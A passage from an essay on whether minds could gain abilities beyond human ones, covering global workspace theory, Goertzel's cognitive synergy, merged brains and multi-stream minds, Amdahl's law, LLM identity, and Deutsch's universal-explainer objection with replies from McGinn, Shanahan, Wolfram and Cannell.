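3. The strongest signal wins and briefly suppresses the others.
4. The winner's information becomes available to every module, and each module either uses it or ignores it.
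5. The information can stay in the workspace after the original sight or sound has gone, so the mind can use it in several steps of reasoning.

In the two-coin example, the module watching coin A wins a round and broadcasts "heads", and another module stores the report. In a later round, the module watching coin B broadcasts "tails". The module that stored the first report can now compare the two reports and answer that the coins differ. The workspace brings the reports together, but the system still needs a module that can compare them.

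A workspace also needs fewer links. Connecting every pair of 100 modules directly would take 4,950 links, while connecting each module to a shared channel takes 100. A new sense would need only one link to reach the rest of the mind.

Linked modules need a way to translate between them, because a vision module and a hearing module represent the world differently. Scientific American describes a solution from the neuroscientists Ryota Kanai and Rufin VanRullen, based on machine translation. A network trained on English maps words so that those with similar uses are close together, as does one trained on French. Because both languages describe the same world, the two maps have much the same shape, and rotating one to fit the other matches "love" with "amour". Kanai and VanRullen think the same method could match images with words.

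The workspace holds very little at a time. The computer scientist Stanley Franklin built a program based on Baars's theory, and it missed information whenever its attention shifted, much as people do. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio considers the limit useful because it forces a mind to find the simple rules behind a complicated world. But the limit also explains why people cannot count a crowd at a glance. If visual information reaches the counting faculty through a narrow channel, a person can count only a few heads at a time.

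If the theory is right, a machine that copied the workspace would gain a link between faculties that humans already have. According to a contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), all mammals have this link. If so, a workspace alone can't explain what separates humans from other mammals. Researchers have also reported workspace-like structure in AI models that nobody designed to have it.

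Direct links that bypass the workspace are the more promising source of new abilities. The mathematicians Manuel and Lenore Blum suggest that people form such links through practice. Someone learning to ride a bicycle has to think about each movement until the modules involved can coordinate directly. A machine could perhaps form links that humans never do, such as one between vision and exact counting. The theory remains unsettled, and Baars told Musser that he constantly doubts how good it is.

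### Goertzel's cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has put a workspace into his own systems, has a more specific account of when links help. He thinks a mental process often gets stuck, and that another process that works differently can get it moving again. He calls this "cognitive synergy". Here "synergy" means that processes help one another, which is different from its meaning in the example of the two coins.

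Suppose a process that works with symbols has to find a formula for the sum of the first *n* odd numbers. It adds 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 and gets 16, but doesn't find a proof of a general rule. A process that works with pictures can draw the same numbers as dots. Three dots placed around two sides of the first dot make a 2-by-2 square, five more make a 3-by-3 square, and seven more make a 4-by-4 square. Each odd number extends the square by one row and one column, so the sum is *n*². The first process can then use this result to continue its work.

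Goertzel's formal version, from *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) summarises it. The model starts with a formal notion of "stuckness". It then associates mental processes with functors, which carry one system of objects and arrows into another while preserving its structure. Natural transformations are systematic ways of getting from one functor to another, and they represent the exchange between processes. In a diagram of these arrows, several paths can lead from the same starting point to the same result. Goertzel proposes that cognitive synergy corresponds to an inequality between the costs of such paths. For a stuck process A and a helper B, the idea in simplified form is:

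cost of translating from A to B + cost of B's work + cost of translating back < cost of A continuing alone

Suppose the symbolic process would need 50 more steps alone. If translating the problem into a picture and translating the result back take 3 steps each, and working with the picture takes 4, the detour takes 10 steps and saves 40. This is close to a comparison with the best single module at equal computation, but it leaves out the steps spent finding a process that helps. If the system first tries four unhelpful processes at 10 steps each, the total rises to 50 and the advantage disappears.

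The inequality also covers two different gains. If A would have succeeded alone after 50 steps, the link only saves time, but if A would never have succeeded alone, the joined system has an ability that A lacked.

There is little evidence yet that cognitive synergy makes real systems more capable. The formal model proposes what the synergy would consist of but does not measure it. Examples such as the odd numbers show that useful detours exist, but people already take that one. A proper test would compare a working system with and without its links and count the effort spent choosing helpers.

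### The economist and the physicist

Finding the right helper is also the difficulty in an example from *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012). They imagine an economist and a physicist whose brains are joined by artificial connections similar to those between the two halves of a single brain. A phenomenon in economics may be related to one in physics in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice, so each expert would miss the relationship alone. They could find it by explaining the two phenomena to each other at length, but they would first have to know that the explanation was worth the effort.

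Suppose two people each know 1,000 phenomena well. That gives them a million pairs to discuss, which would take 500 years at an hour per pair and 2,000 working hours a year. Sotala and Valpola think a mind formed by joining theirs would notice connections between the phenomena quickly and with little effort.

People sometimes find such connections without linking their brains. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, solved their equation for the price of a stock option by converting it into the heat equation from physics. Fischer Black had studied physics before finance. A joined economist and physicist would have an ability neither had alone, but a single person who knew both fields might match them. To exceed every human, a joined mind would need to find connections that depend on more knowledge than one person can acquire in a lifetime, perhaps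 from a dozen fields.

The joined mind would also need a way to find the right pair among the million, since having both sets of knowledge doesn't guarantee that related ideas will come to mind together. Sotala and Valpola describe a model of attention that might help, in which each area of the cortex has several things it could represent, and support from other areas influences which one it does. An idea from economics and a related idea from physics might strengthen each other this way until the joined mind noticed them. But Sotala and Valpola expect that a mind made by directly connecting two biological brains would have only one focus of attention. It could recall what both people knew, but it would still have to think through the possible connections one at a time.

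## The argument for one mind with many simultaneous streams of thought

The joined economist and physicist would need 500 years to think through their million pairs of phenomena one at a time. With a hundred streams of thought they could finish in five years, and each stream could store its discoveries in a memory that all the others could read.

A mind like this is scattered, meaning that its streams share memory or goals without a single focus of attention. People come close when they talk while driving a familiar road, but the driving is mostly habit, and many drivers stop talking when the traffic gets difficult. In a scattered mind, every stream could do demanding work at the same time.

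### Minsky's society of mind and Goertzel's mindplex

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave the best-known account of a mind without a central self. He argued that intelligence comes from many small processes, none of them intelligent and none directing all the rest. When a child builds a tower of blocks, a process he called Builder relies on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place, and these rely on simpler ones for seeing and moving.

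Minsky's theory is about ordinary human minds, so it doesn't show that a mind could have more streams than a human has. It does weaken one objection to the scattered mind, that a mind must have a single part in control. But the streams of a scattered mind are more like a group of people, because each could reason, whereas Minsky's processes are much too simple to follow an argument.

In a 2003 essay, Ben Goertzel describes a "mindplex", a collection of intelligent systems that constantly exchange large amounts of information. Each system has its own centre of attention and control, and the whole has another. Goertzel considers a mindplex more unified than a human society, whose members exchange little except words and gestures, but less unified than a person. A scattered mind in the strict sense would be less unified than a mindplex, because it would have no centre of attention for the whole.

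### Six humans, one human and six chimpanzees

Yudkowsky suggests that the sharp distinction between groups and individuals may be peculiar to humans, because information moves easily within one person's brain but slowly between people. Advanced AIs could probably share thoughts, memories and skills directly, in their existing form, so there might be no obvious line between a group of AIs and a single AI. A single AI might also run several threads of thought to simulate different points of view. He thinks it's possible that no project would ever choose to divide its hardware among multiple AIs.

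In his view, people cooperate on difficult problems because individual human brainpower is limited and nobody can build one big human. One human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees, much larger than the fair advantage six humans have over one human.

The comparison between the human and the chimpanzees supports bigger minds more than it supports more streams of thought. The human presumably has one demanding stream, while the chimpanzees have six between them. If the human wins because that one stream is better, the quality of a stream matters more than the number of streams. Yudkowsky gives a reason to pool hardware in one mind, but that mind could use the hardware for a single, better stream.

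He also points out that a computer can use serial speed to imitate parallel processing, while neurons cannot do the reverse. A processor a hundred times faster than one stream requires could run a hundred streams by giving each a brief turn. Its owner can choose between one fast stream and many slower ones, but someone with a hundred slow processors has less choice. Sotala observed in 2012 that growth in computing power increasingly came from adding processors.

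### Sotala and Valpola's design

In Sotala and Valpola's biased competition model of attention, the areas of the cortex tend to settle on the same object or event, and that agreement is the focus of attention. A second train of thought would need some of the same neurons to hold a different pattern, and the two patterns would interfere.

Connecting two brains directly would extend this competition across both. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres link the two halves of a human brain, and Sotala and Valpola guess that joining two minds would take at least millions. They expect the two minds would become one, the reverse of what they believe happened to split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut those fibres. If someone later separated the brains, the two streams might return, but each would lose access to the other's knowledge. A direct connection would therefore allow shared knowledge or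 several streams, but not both at once.

To get both, they propose a mediating component called an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The brain and the exocortex learn to interpret each other's signals, which would take at least days and more likely months or years.
2. The exocortex takes over a growing share of the person's thinking, perhaps eventually all of it.
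3. It runs two or more patterns of activity at once and keeps them from interfering.
4. Each stream learns by changing the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons.
5. The exocortex combines these changes in one set of synapses that every stream uses, so each stream can remember what the others have learned.

The streams therefore have separate short-term activity but share a long-term memory. Sotala and Valpola think brains are already suited to moving memories around. They report that in some mammals, which sleep with one half of the brain at a time, the half that slept remembers what happened only after both halves have been awake together.

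The fifth step has a partial precedent in AI. Developers often train a neural network by giving copies of it different data and averaging the changes computed for each copy. But those copies don't have separate trains of thought, and nobody has built an exocortex. Sotala and Valpola list as an open question what a mind would need in order to have several conscious thought processes.

### What the extra streams could do

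A mind with several simultaneous streams of thought could hold rival models of a situation at the same time. A detective who suspects the gardener may read each new clue as evidence of the gardener's guilt. If the detective had two streams of thought, one stream could assume that the gardener did it and the other that the cook did, and each could interpret every clue as it arrived. A careful detective with only one stream can switch between the theories, but may forget how they interpreted an earlier clue under the other theory.

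A mind with more streams might also notice what focused attention misses. Sotala and Valpola give the example of someone looking for an empty seat in a cinema who doesn't see friends waving. They also cite an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in which people following a basketball game often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. A second stream could watch for surprises while the first followed the ball. However, a simple alarm that interrupted the main stream whenever something large and unexpected appeared would probably detect the gorilla too. Two friends who divided the work would probably also see it, so the advantage is only over a person working alone.

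Sotala expects that extra parallel power could also work like a larger working memory, letting a mind consider more factors in one decision. Someone choosing a house can think about only a few things at once, while a mind with many streams of thought could use a separate stream for each factor, such as the price, the commute, the schools and the damp in the cellar. This works well if the factors are independent. Otherwise, some stream still has to compare the others' results, as in the example of the two coins.

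In support, Sotala cites evidence that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. But as far as anyone knows, the larger brains in these comparisons don't have more streams of thought. The correlation suggests that more parallel hardware can improve a mind, perhaps by improving its single stream of thought.

### Amdahl's law

Adding streams may do little for a mind's speed. Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, then *n* processors speed up the task by a factor of:

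1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose that 90% of a task can run in parallel and there are 100 processors:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) = 1 / 0.109 ≈ 9.2

If a tenth of a task must be done sequentially, ten processors make the task about 5.3 times faster, and a hundred make it only about 9.2 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than 10 times faster, because the sequential tenth still takes the same time.

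Sotala replies that a mind can use parallel power for breadth instead of speed. He draws on the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that when people get more processors, they usually take on larger problems, and that in practice the parallel part of the work grows while the sequential part stays about the same.

A mind with one stream of thought might take 10 hours to frame a problem and make a final choice, and 90 hours to examine 900 options at six minutes each. With a hundred streams, it could examine the same options in 0.9 hours and finish in 10.9 hours instead of 100. Or it could still take 100 hours and examine 90,000 options.

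The reply works only if the final choice takes no longer when there are more options. That may be realistic for a physics simulation, where a finer grid needs little extra work at the end, but it is less realistic for a decision. Even at one second each, reading 90,000 reports in sequence would take the mind 25 hours. If each stream forwarded only its best option, the mind would have a hundred to read, but it could miss two options that look poor separately and would work well together.

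### Contradictory conclusions

The streams of a scattered mind will sometimes disagree, since they exist largely to explore different possibilities. Disagreement is manageable if the memory consists of written notes, because one stream can record that the gardener did it, another that the cook did, and both can add their reasons.

Conclusions are harder to reconcile in a memory made of synapses. Suppose one stream's experience would strengthen a connection by 0.1 and another's would weaken it by 0.1. If the exocortex adds the changes, they cancel, and that connection retains no trace of either experience. Sotala and Valpola say the system has to combine the changes, but they don't say how it should handle a conflict.

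Merged minds can also develop conflicting goals. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge because both want to promote communism. After further study, one comes to favour Leninism and the other Maoism, or one decides that communism doesn't work. The two might then want to separate. They think a longer and deeper union may make such conflicts less likely, and add that ordinary people also have plenty of contradictory preferences.

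Sotala is more optimistic about copies of a single mind. If the copies had the same goals and no self-interest, they could cooperate perfectly and would need no system to prevent cheating. A reader commenting on *The Artificial Self*, a paper about AI identity, accepts that AI instances may coordinate unusually well but thinks this is mainly true of groups designed to work on the same task. Even perfectly loyal copies can disagree about facts. If they were so alike that they never disagreed, they would also tend to make the same mistakes, and the mind would gain less from having many of them.

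### Who decides

A mind with one body cannot turn left and right at the same time, so its streams need a way to choose one action. If one stream makes the final decision, it has to take in what the others have found. The mind then has something close to a single focus of attention again, at least for decisions, and the work done there is part of the sequential portion of the task in Amdahl's law.

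Voting avoids a central stream but can produce a position that no stream holds. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied this problem in groups of people. Here three streams vote on the detective's case:

| | The gardener had the key | Whoever had the key did it | The gardener did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stream 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Stream 3 | No | Yes | No |
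| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each stream is consistent, because it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The mind could avoid this by voting only on the premises, but then it would accuse the gardener when two of its three streams think the gardener is innocent.

Minsky suggests another way to end a conflict. When the parts of a process conflict for too long, the process weakens and a rival takes over. If Builder and another process called Wrecker keep conflicting over whether to add to the tower or knock it down, the child may lose interest in blocks and look for something to eat. This keeps a mind from getting stuck, but it doesn't settle which action was right.

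Companies and universities face all of these problems. Sotala discusses an argument that such organisations are already intelligent agents more powerful than any person, and that advanced AI would make them stronger without changing their nature. He replies that organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that small interest groups often take over their goals. Streams with a common memory and no private interests would avoid some of this, but they would still need to put effort into coordination, as teams of AI agents already do.

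### One mind or many

A scattered mind might be better described as a group whose members communicate very well. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguishes ordinary communication from a direct connection. Two minds have a direct connection if they can share mental states the way a single person's mind does, for example when one stores an experience in memory and the other later retrieves it. In ordinary communication, one mind acts, and the other must perceive and interpret the action. The streams in Sotala and Valpola's design would have a direct connection. But Sebo calls minds connected in this way "networked", which allows that they could still be two minds.

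Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) doubt that the question of whether a system has one mind or many always has an answer. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, they adapt an example from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, in which a central computer is in contact with 200 robots. If the computer does all the thinking and the robots only send it sights and sounds, there is presumably one mind with many sense organs. If the robots do all the thinking and the computer only passes on messages, there are presumably 200 minds. When the computer and the robots each do a substantial part of the thinking, Schwitzgebel and Nelson think there may be neither definitely one mind nor definitely many.

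*Why do individuals matter?* makes the related argument that several humans could form one "group person" and that one human could be several persons, whereas Kant and other Enlightenment thinkers assumed that each human being is exactly one person. If so, Yudkowsky may be right that the line between group and individual isn't a fixed feature of minds. But it is then less clear what it means to say that one mind has an ability no human mind has, because someone could always reply that a group has it. When it is unclear whether a system is one mind or a group, its abilities can still be tested against a single person's, but the result shouldn't count as proof that the system is one mind.

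### Shanahan on the "I" in language models

Language models already run as many instances at once. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks what "I" could refer to when such a model uses it. The word might refer to the model itself, meaning its design and the numerical weights learned in training, to the running process that serves many users together, to the single instance that serves one of them, or to one conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers has a similar list, according to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025).

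Shanahan thinks that what a chatbot's "I" refers to can change with the context. If a chatbot says that a conversation will help it improve, "I" has to refer to something beyond that conversation, because any training on it will come later. But if a user complains that the chatbot said something different a few minutes ago in another window, the chatbot can reasonably deny it, and "I" then refers only to the current conversation.

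He compares these systems with Samantha, the AI in the film *Her*. Samantha tells the main character that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with hundreds of them. She can keep count, so her conversations must share information, which makes her a good fictional example of a scattered mind. By contrast, the instances in Shanahan's account have no access to one another's memories. They start with the same knowledge and much the same dispositions, but then diverge like copies of one person.

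Each conversation is also a piece of text, and anyone can edit it, copy it, merge it with another or continue it with a different model. Shanahan observes that doing this to a human self would violate its integrity. These operations could be useful to a mind spread across many conversations, since pasting one instance's notes into another's conversation is a crude way to share memory.

He concludes that none of the candidates qualifies as a lasting self, and he compares this to the Buddhist idea of emptiness. In his view, there is no hidden fact about what "I" refers to, so people will have to agree on a useful way of talking about these systems.

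Other writers do try to say where one mind ends and another begins, and they disagree. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a conversation in which a model's helpful character gradually turns into a very different one. One view is that a single mind has changed character, and another is that a new individual has replaced the old one. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character can be one continuous mind even if several models take turns producing it. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, complain that much of the literature assumes an answer without a framework for counting these systems.

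Counting a system's parts won't settle whether it is one mind with many streams of thought. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that a user sees one name and one "I" where there may be several model calls, a database and a search tool. That is almost the reverse of one mind with many streams, because many processes produce what looks like a single stream.

Shanahan's 2025 paper is about chatbots like those of early 2024, and it explicitly excludes memory that lasts between conversations. He gave a similar account in a talk in London in May 2026. According to the summary in ChainCatcher's *Full Text of Google Chief Scientist Shanahan's Speech* (2026), lasting memory and long-running tasks may give such systems a more stable identity. If many instances could read and write the same memory while working, they would also have much of what Samantha has and Shanahan's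 chatbots lack.

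## The objection that humans can already think anything

Some critics argue that a human could work out anything that a mind with more faculties, links or streams could, though more slowly and with more notes. Samantha, for example, holds thousands of conversations at once, which no person can do, but someone with enough time could have the same conversations one after another and keep notes on them.

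### Pencil and paper

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. A table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next, based on the symbol it reads and its current state. Turing proved that one such machine is universal, meaning it can do the work of any other whose rules are written on its tape.

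A person can follow such a table too, and the argument builds on that:

1. A person with pencil, paper and enough time can do whatever a universal Turing machine does.
2. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any physical object can.
3. Minds are physical, and their thinking is computation.
4. A person can therefore carry out the computation behind any mind's thinking, so minds can differ only in speed and memory.

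Turing's proof doesn't establish the second step, because it covers idealised machines, not everything in nature. But nobody has found a physical process that can compute something these machines can't. Even quantum computers, which are much faster at some problems, compute the same functions. Some philosophers reject the third step because they doubt that a simulated mind would feel anything. That doubt matters less here, because a test of ability only measures whether the answers are right.

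Method can also make up for a small memory. Suppose a person wants to know whether the number of heads in a row of twenty coins is even. Seeing only nineteen of the coins gives no clue to the answer, but the person can go along the row one coin at a time and remember only whether the number of heads so far is even or odd.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, gives the best-known version of the objection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if the brain lacks only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it lacks something no amount of computing could supply, part of the world is inexplicable to us, and Deutsch thinks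 believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural.

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. He guesses that any true AI would also be a universal explainer, and therefore a person. Later defenders make both claims. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* holds that people are limited only by memory and processing speed, and can always add more of both. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* denies that making language models larger will ever produce a universal explainer.

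In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considers whether a mind might need special hardware for some kinds of thought. He imagines someone born without the part of the brain that produces love. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do its job and let the person feel love. He would presumably treat Yudkowsky's code sense as another computing component that anyone could add.

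Deutsch also told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a fully human mind, if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. If he is right, apes already have adequate hardware, yet no ape understands quantum theory. Deutsch would agree that the difference lies in the program. But the mathematics of computation applies to apes too, so it can't show that humans can understand everything. He needs a separate reason to think that no program could surpass the human one as far as the human one surpasses the ape's.

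His reason is that explanation is all or nothing. On his account, a cat that works out how to open a door is using a sophisticated inherited program and doesn't explain anything. He thinks humans gained the ability to explain in a single jump, and he knows of no plausible argument for a further level. He calls this assumption tentative in the book.

### Thirty-two million years

The reply from practice accepts all of this and asks how long it would take. Suppose a machine solves a problem in 10¹⁵ elementary steps, and a person repeats them by hand at one step a second, without sleeping. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds:

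10¹⁵ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷ years

At one step per second, a person would need about 32 million years to carry out the 10¹⁵ steps that a fast computer can do in a second. A careful person who slipped only once in a billion steps would still make about a million mistakes. And 10¹⁵ steps is not many for a mind. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, so updating each of them just ten times would take that many steps.

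Deutsch accepts that such limits exist. He says that people would need longer than the age of the universe to solve many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. But he answers that people can use whatever technology makes another mind fast. That is a fair answer about what humanity could eventually do, but the comparison here is with an unaided person.

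The psychologist Steven Pinker challenged Deutsch on this in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch had said that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, and Pinker replied that it would be a poor choice for video games. Deutsch agreed that demanding graphics will probably always need special chips, and added that input and output are not universal in the way computation is. For example, no program can give a washing machine a camera.

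Bostrom distinguishes a mind's *direct reach*, the tasks it is itself good at, from its *indirect reach*, which also includes what it could get done by first creating a different kind of mind. *Superintelligence 5* summarises his view that speed, collective and quality superintelligences differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. For example, a very fast mind with no code sense might spend a thousand subjective years designing one.

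By the same reasoning, if humans can build a superintelligence, their indirect reach is as great as the superintelligence's. Deutsch's claim is most convincing when applied to indirect reach. The claim that joined modules could do what no human mind can is about direct reach, so both claims could be true.

### Following a program without understanding it

Even with 32 million years, the person with the pencil might finish without understanding the result. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, one commenter says that with unlimited time and paper he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, a simple rule whose results soon become too large to write down in the known universe. But he doesn't think he would understand the result. He says he has to fit something into his picture of the world and be able to rework it in order to understand it.

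Another commenter cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions written in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rulebook. His answers are good, but he doesn't know what any of them mean. If anything there understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and paper. The commenter adds that as a small child he could have learned every operation of Boolean logic, the arithmetic of true and false, without knowing why he was doing it. If he had forgotten the operations, he couldn't have worked them out again.

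This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that being able to compute everything means being able to understand everything. Deutsch probably doesn't think so. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 interview, he calls adding 357 to 753 in one's head "mindless" and contrasts it with creating knowledge. He would therefore probably answer that he never meant executing a program to count as explaining it. A person who wanted to understand the superhuman mind's discovery would look for an explanation of why its steps work instead of copying them.

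That answer protects the theory but weakens the case for it. Turing's theorem concerns execution. If explanation is something else, the theorem no longer supports the claim that people can explain everything, as another commenter in the forum discussion points out. People would also struggle to find a counterexample, because they won't come across an idea that no human can have.

Deutsch told Patel that his own view is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it. He defends it by arguing that claims of insolubility are bad explanations, because someone who says a problem is beyond us without saying why could say the same about any problem. He compares this to suggesting that Patel had been replaced a minute earlier by a robot with a prepared script. He thinks a proposed limit needs an argument to be taken seriously, such as the mathematical proofs that some questions are undecidable.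 Even those proofs don't trouble him much, because if a law of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists could still write it down and study its properties.

This is a good reason not to believe in any particular limit on human thought that is proposed without an argument, but a weaker reason to believe that there are no limits. Every other animal we know of has limits it can't describe, so it isn't arbitrary to suspect that we have some too.

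### McGinn's closed questions

In *The Problem of Consciousness* (1991), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that humans can never grasp whatever it is about the brain that produces consciousness. People know consciousness through introspection and the brain through perception, and he thinks neither could reveal what connects them. He calls a property "cognitively closed" to a mind if that mind's ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of it. Algebra, for example, is presumably closed to dogs.

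McGinn's view is harder for Deutsch to dismiss than Rees's speculation. McGinn thinks the connection is an ordinary natural property that another kind of mind might grasp, so his view doesn't appeal to the supernatural. He also says why humans can't understand the connection, as Deutsch asks.

The weak point in McGinn's argument is his account of how people form concepts. Nobody has perceived or introspected a quantum field. Physicists guessed that quantum fields exist and tested the consequences, and Deutsch thinks all knowledge grows this way. McGinn also points to the long failure of philosophers to agree about the mind, but long failures sometimes end. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and about 25 years later scientists were working it out from starlight.

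If McGinn is right, though, a mind with some third faculty that revealed the connection would have a thought that no human could have, even with unlimited time. This would be very hard to confirm, because people might be able to check the mind's predictions, such as which anaesthetics would work, but they couldn't tell whether its theory made sense.

### Shanahan's post-reflective mind

In *Satori Before Singularity*, Murray Shanahan (2012) looks for a mind that is better than ours in a way that speed, size or numbers couldn't achieve. He thinks human minds have one built-in limit of this kind, a commitment to a deep division between the self and the world.

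Shanahan begins with infants and many animals, which can't distinguish how things seem from how they are. Older children and adults can, so they can investigate the world and discover that they were wrong. They can also wonder whether they are wrong about everything, as in *The Matrix*. Descartes found that the one thing he couldn't doubt was his own thinking. According to Shanahan, this leads to the picture of a self cut off from everything else, and then to questions about how mind and matter are related that nobody can answer.

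Shanahan agrees with McGinn that people are stuck on questions about consciousness because of how their minds work. McGinn thinks we lack the right concepts, while Shanahan thinks we habitually assume that there must be a fact about what consciousness really is. He thinks evolution gave us this habit because our ancestors had to protect themselves as individuals. A "post-reflective" mind would have worked through these questions and stopped being troubled by them. He finds hints of this in Wittgenstein's later philosophy and in Zen Buddhism.

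To show how a mind could lack the habit, Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about creatures that often split and merge. When one splits, both successors inherit its memories, and when two merge, the new one keeps as much as possible from each. In Shanahan's version, they stay whole long enough to follow a line of thought. They could do science and worry about being deceived. But they would more naturally conclude "there is thought" than Descartes's "I think, I am", because there would be no lasting "I" to think about. A society of AIs could live like this more easily than animals could, since software is easy to copy and merge.

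It isn't clear that a post-reflective mind would have a new ability. It would be free of a philosophical problem, but so is someone who has never taken any interest in philosophy. Shanahan acknowledges this and says the difference is that the post-reflective mind has confronted the questions first, but nobody knows how to test for that from the outside. He also allows that a few people may have reached this state after decades of mental training, although the evidence is poor. If they have, humans can overcome the limit but rarely do.

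### Wolfram on bigger brains

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram expects bigger brains to go further than ours, even though he accepts that computation is universal. He thinks almost any system above a low threshold can perform computations as sophisticated as any other's. But brains do a particular kind of computation. They reduce a large amount of sensory information to a few decisions, and they have to find shortcuts to do it.

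The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n*², so there is a shortcut for adding them. Many processes seem to have no such shortcut. One example starts with an endless row of cells, all white except for a black one in the middle. At each step, all the cells update together: if a cell or its right neighbour is black, the cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, and otherwise it takes the same colour as its left neighbour. The middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and so on, with no pattern that anyone has found. Nobody knows how to get its millionth colour without the work of running the rule. Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if the only general way to find out what it will do is to go through its steps.

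Such processes always contain some regularities, which he calls pockets of reducibility, and he thinks people capture them with concepts and scientific laws. Human languages have about 30,000 common words each, while artificial neural networks can already contain millions of concept-like patterns, most of which have no name. A brain with far more neurons could presumably hold more concepts, keep more in working memory than the five to seven items humans can, and build layers of abstraction that we never reach. It could also know enough about many subjects to find "grand analogies" between them, such as an idea from relativity that helps to explain evolution. He thinks this is where bigger brains or AIs could do something fundamentally beyond us.

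No finite brain could escape irreducibility, however. A mind with a million times our neurons would still have to run the rule to learn the colour of the middle cell, though it might run it faster. So would a mind with extra modules, because there is no shortcut for them to perceive. More neurons wouldn't produce several streams of thought either. Wolfram thinks that would take a different architecture, in which thoughts can branch and merge.

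His essay is informed speculation, based mostly on how neural networks have improved with size and how animals' brains differ. He is also ambivalent about how strange the new thoughts would be. In his experience, most higher abstractions turn out to need familiar kinds of reasoning once they are understood, and people now learn programming ideas that once seemed impenetrable. He suspects that reaching the next level depends partly on brain capacity and partly on education, and Deutsch is right to the extent that it depends on education.

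### Which kind of novelty survives

The objection shows that humans could, in principle, compute anything a joined mind could. If the code sense finds that two long programs always give the same output, a person with the same programs and unlimited time could carry out the same computation. It is still open whether people could also *understand* everything such a mind understood, because neither Deutsch's argument that they could nor McGinn's argument that they couldn't is conclusive.

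An ability can still be new in the sense that none of the system's parts has it, or that no human has it in practice. For example, no person could work out an answer that would take them 32 million years, even if a machine could do it in a second.

Deutsch's own remedy resembles what proponents of new modules recommend. The person who couldn't feel love gains the ability when someone connects a device to their brain, and compared with an unaided person's mind, theirs now has a new module. Deutsch would say that the device only adds computing capacity. If he is right, a general-purpose system with the right program could do the same thing without a specially designed part.

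## The objection that one general learner needs no added modules

A general-purpose computer does nothing useful until it has a program. Proponents of new modules imagine a designer who writes a program for each domain, such as coding. Their critics think the designer is unnecessary because, with enough data and computing power, a good general learning method will find the program itself, and usually a better one than a person would have written.

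These critics can reject Deutsch's view that human thought has no limits and accept that machines may far surpass people. They need only deny that anyone has to assemble such a machine from specialised parts.

### Inherited modules and learned ones

Jacob Cannell applies this view to people in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He thinks people inherit only a way of learning, a system of rewards, a rough layout of the brain and a small library of simple circuits, and learn the rest. He argues against the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe the mind as a collection of programs that evolved for particular problems, such as recognising faces, finding food and choosing a mate.

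He doesn't deny that adult brains have modules, but he thinks patches of cortex start out as general-purpose processors and become specialised because of the data they receive.

One of his arguments is that a genome can hold very little information. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron from 100 billion, so a list of where every connection ends would need roughly 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits:

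(3.7 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 600,000

The list would be about 600,000 times too long for the genome, so nobody inherits a complete wiring diagram. But a short rule can generate a lot of structure, as in Wolfram's rows of black and white cells, and genes might specify a module that way. Cannell himself thinks the genome uses simple rules to lay out the connections between large brain areas, and he admits that such arguments are hard to quantify.

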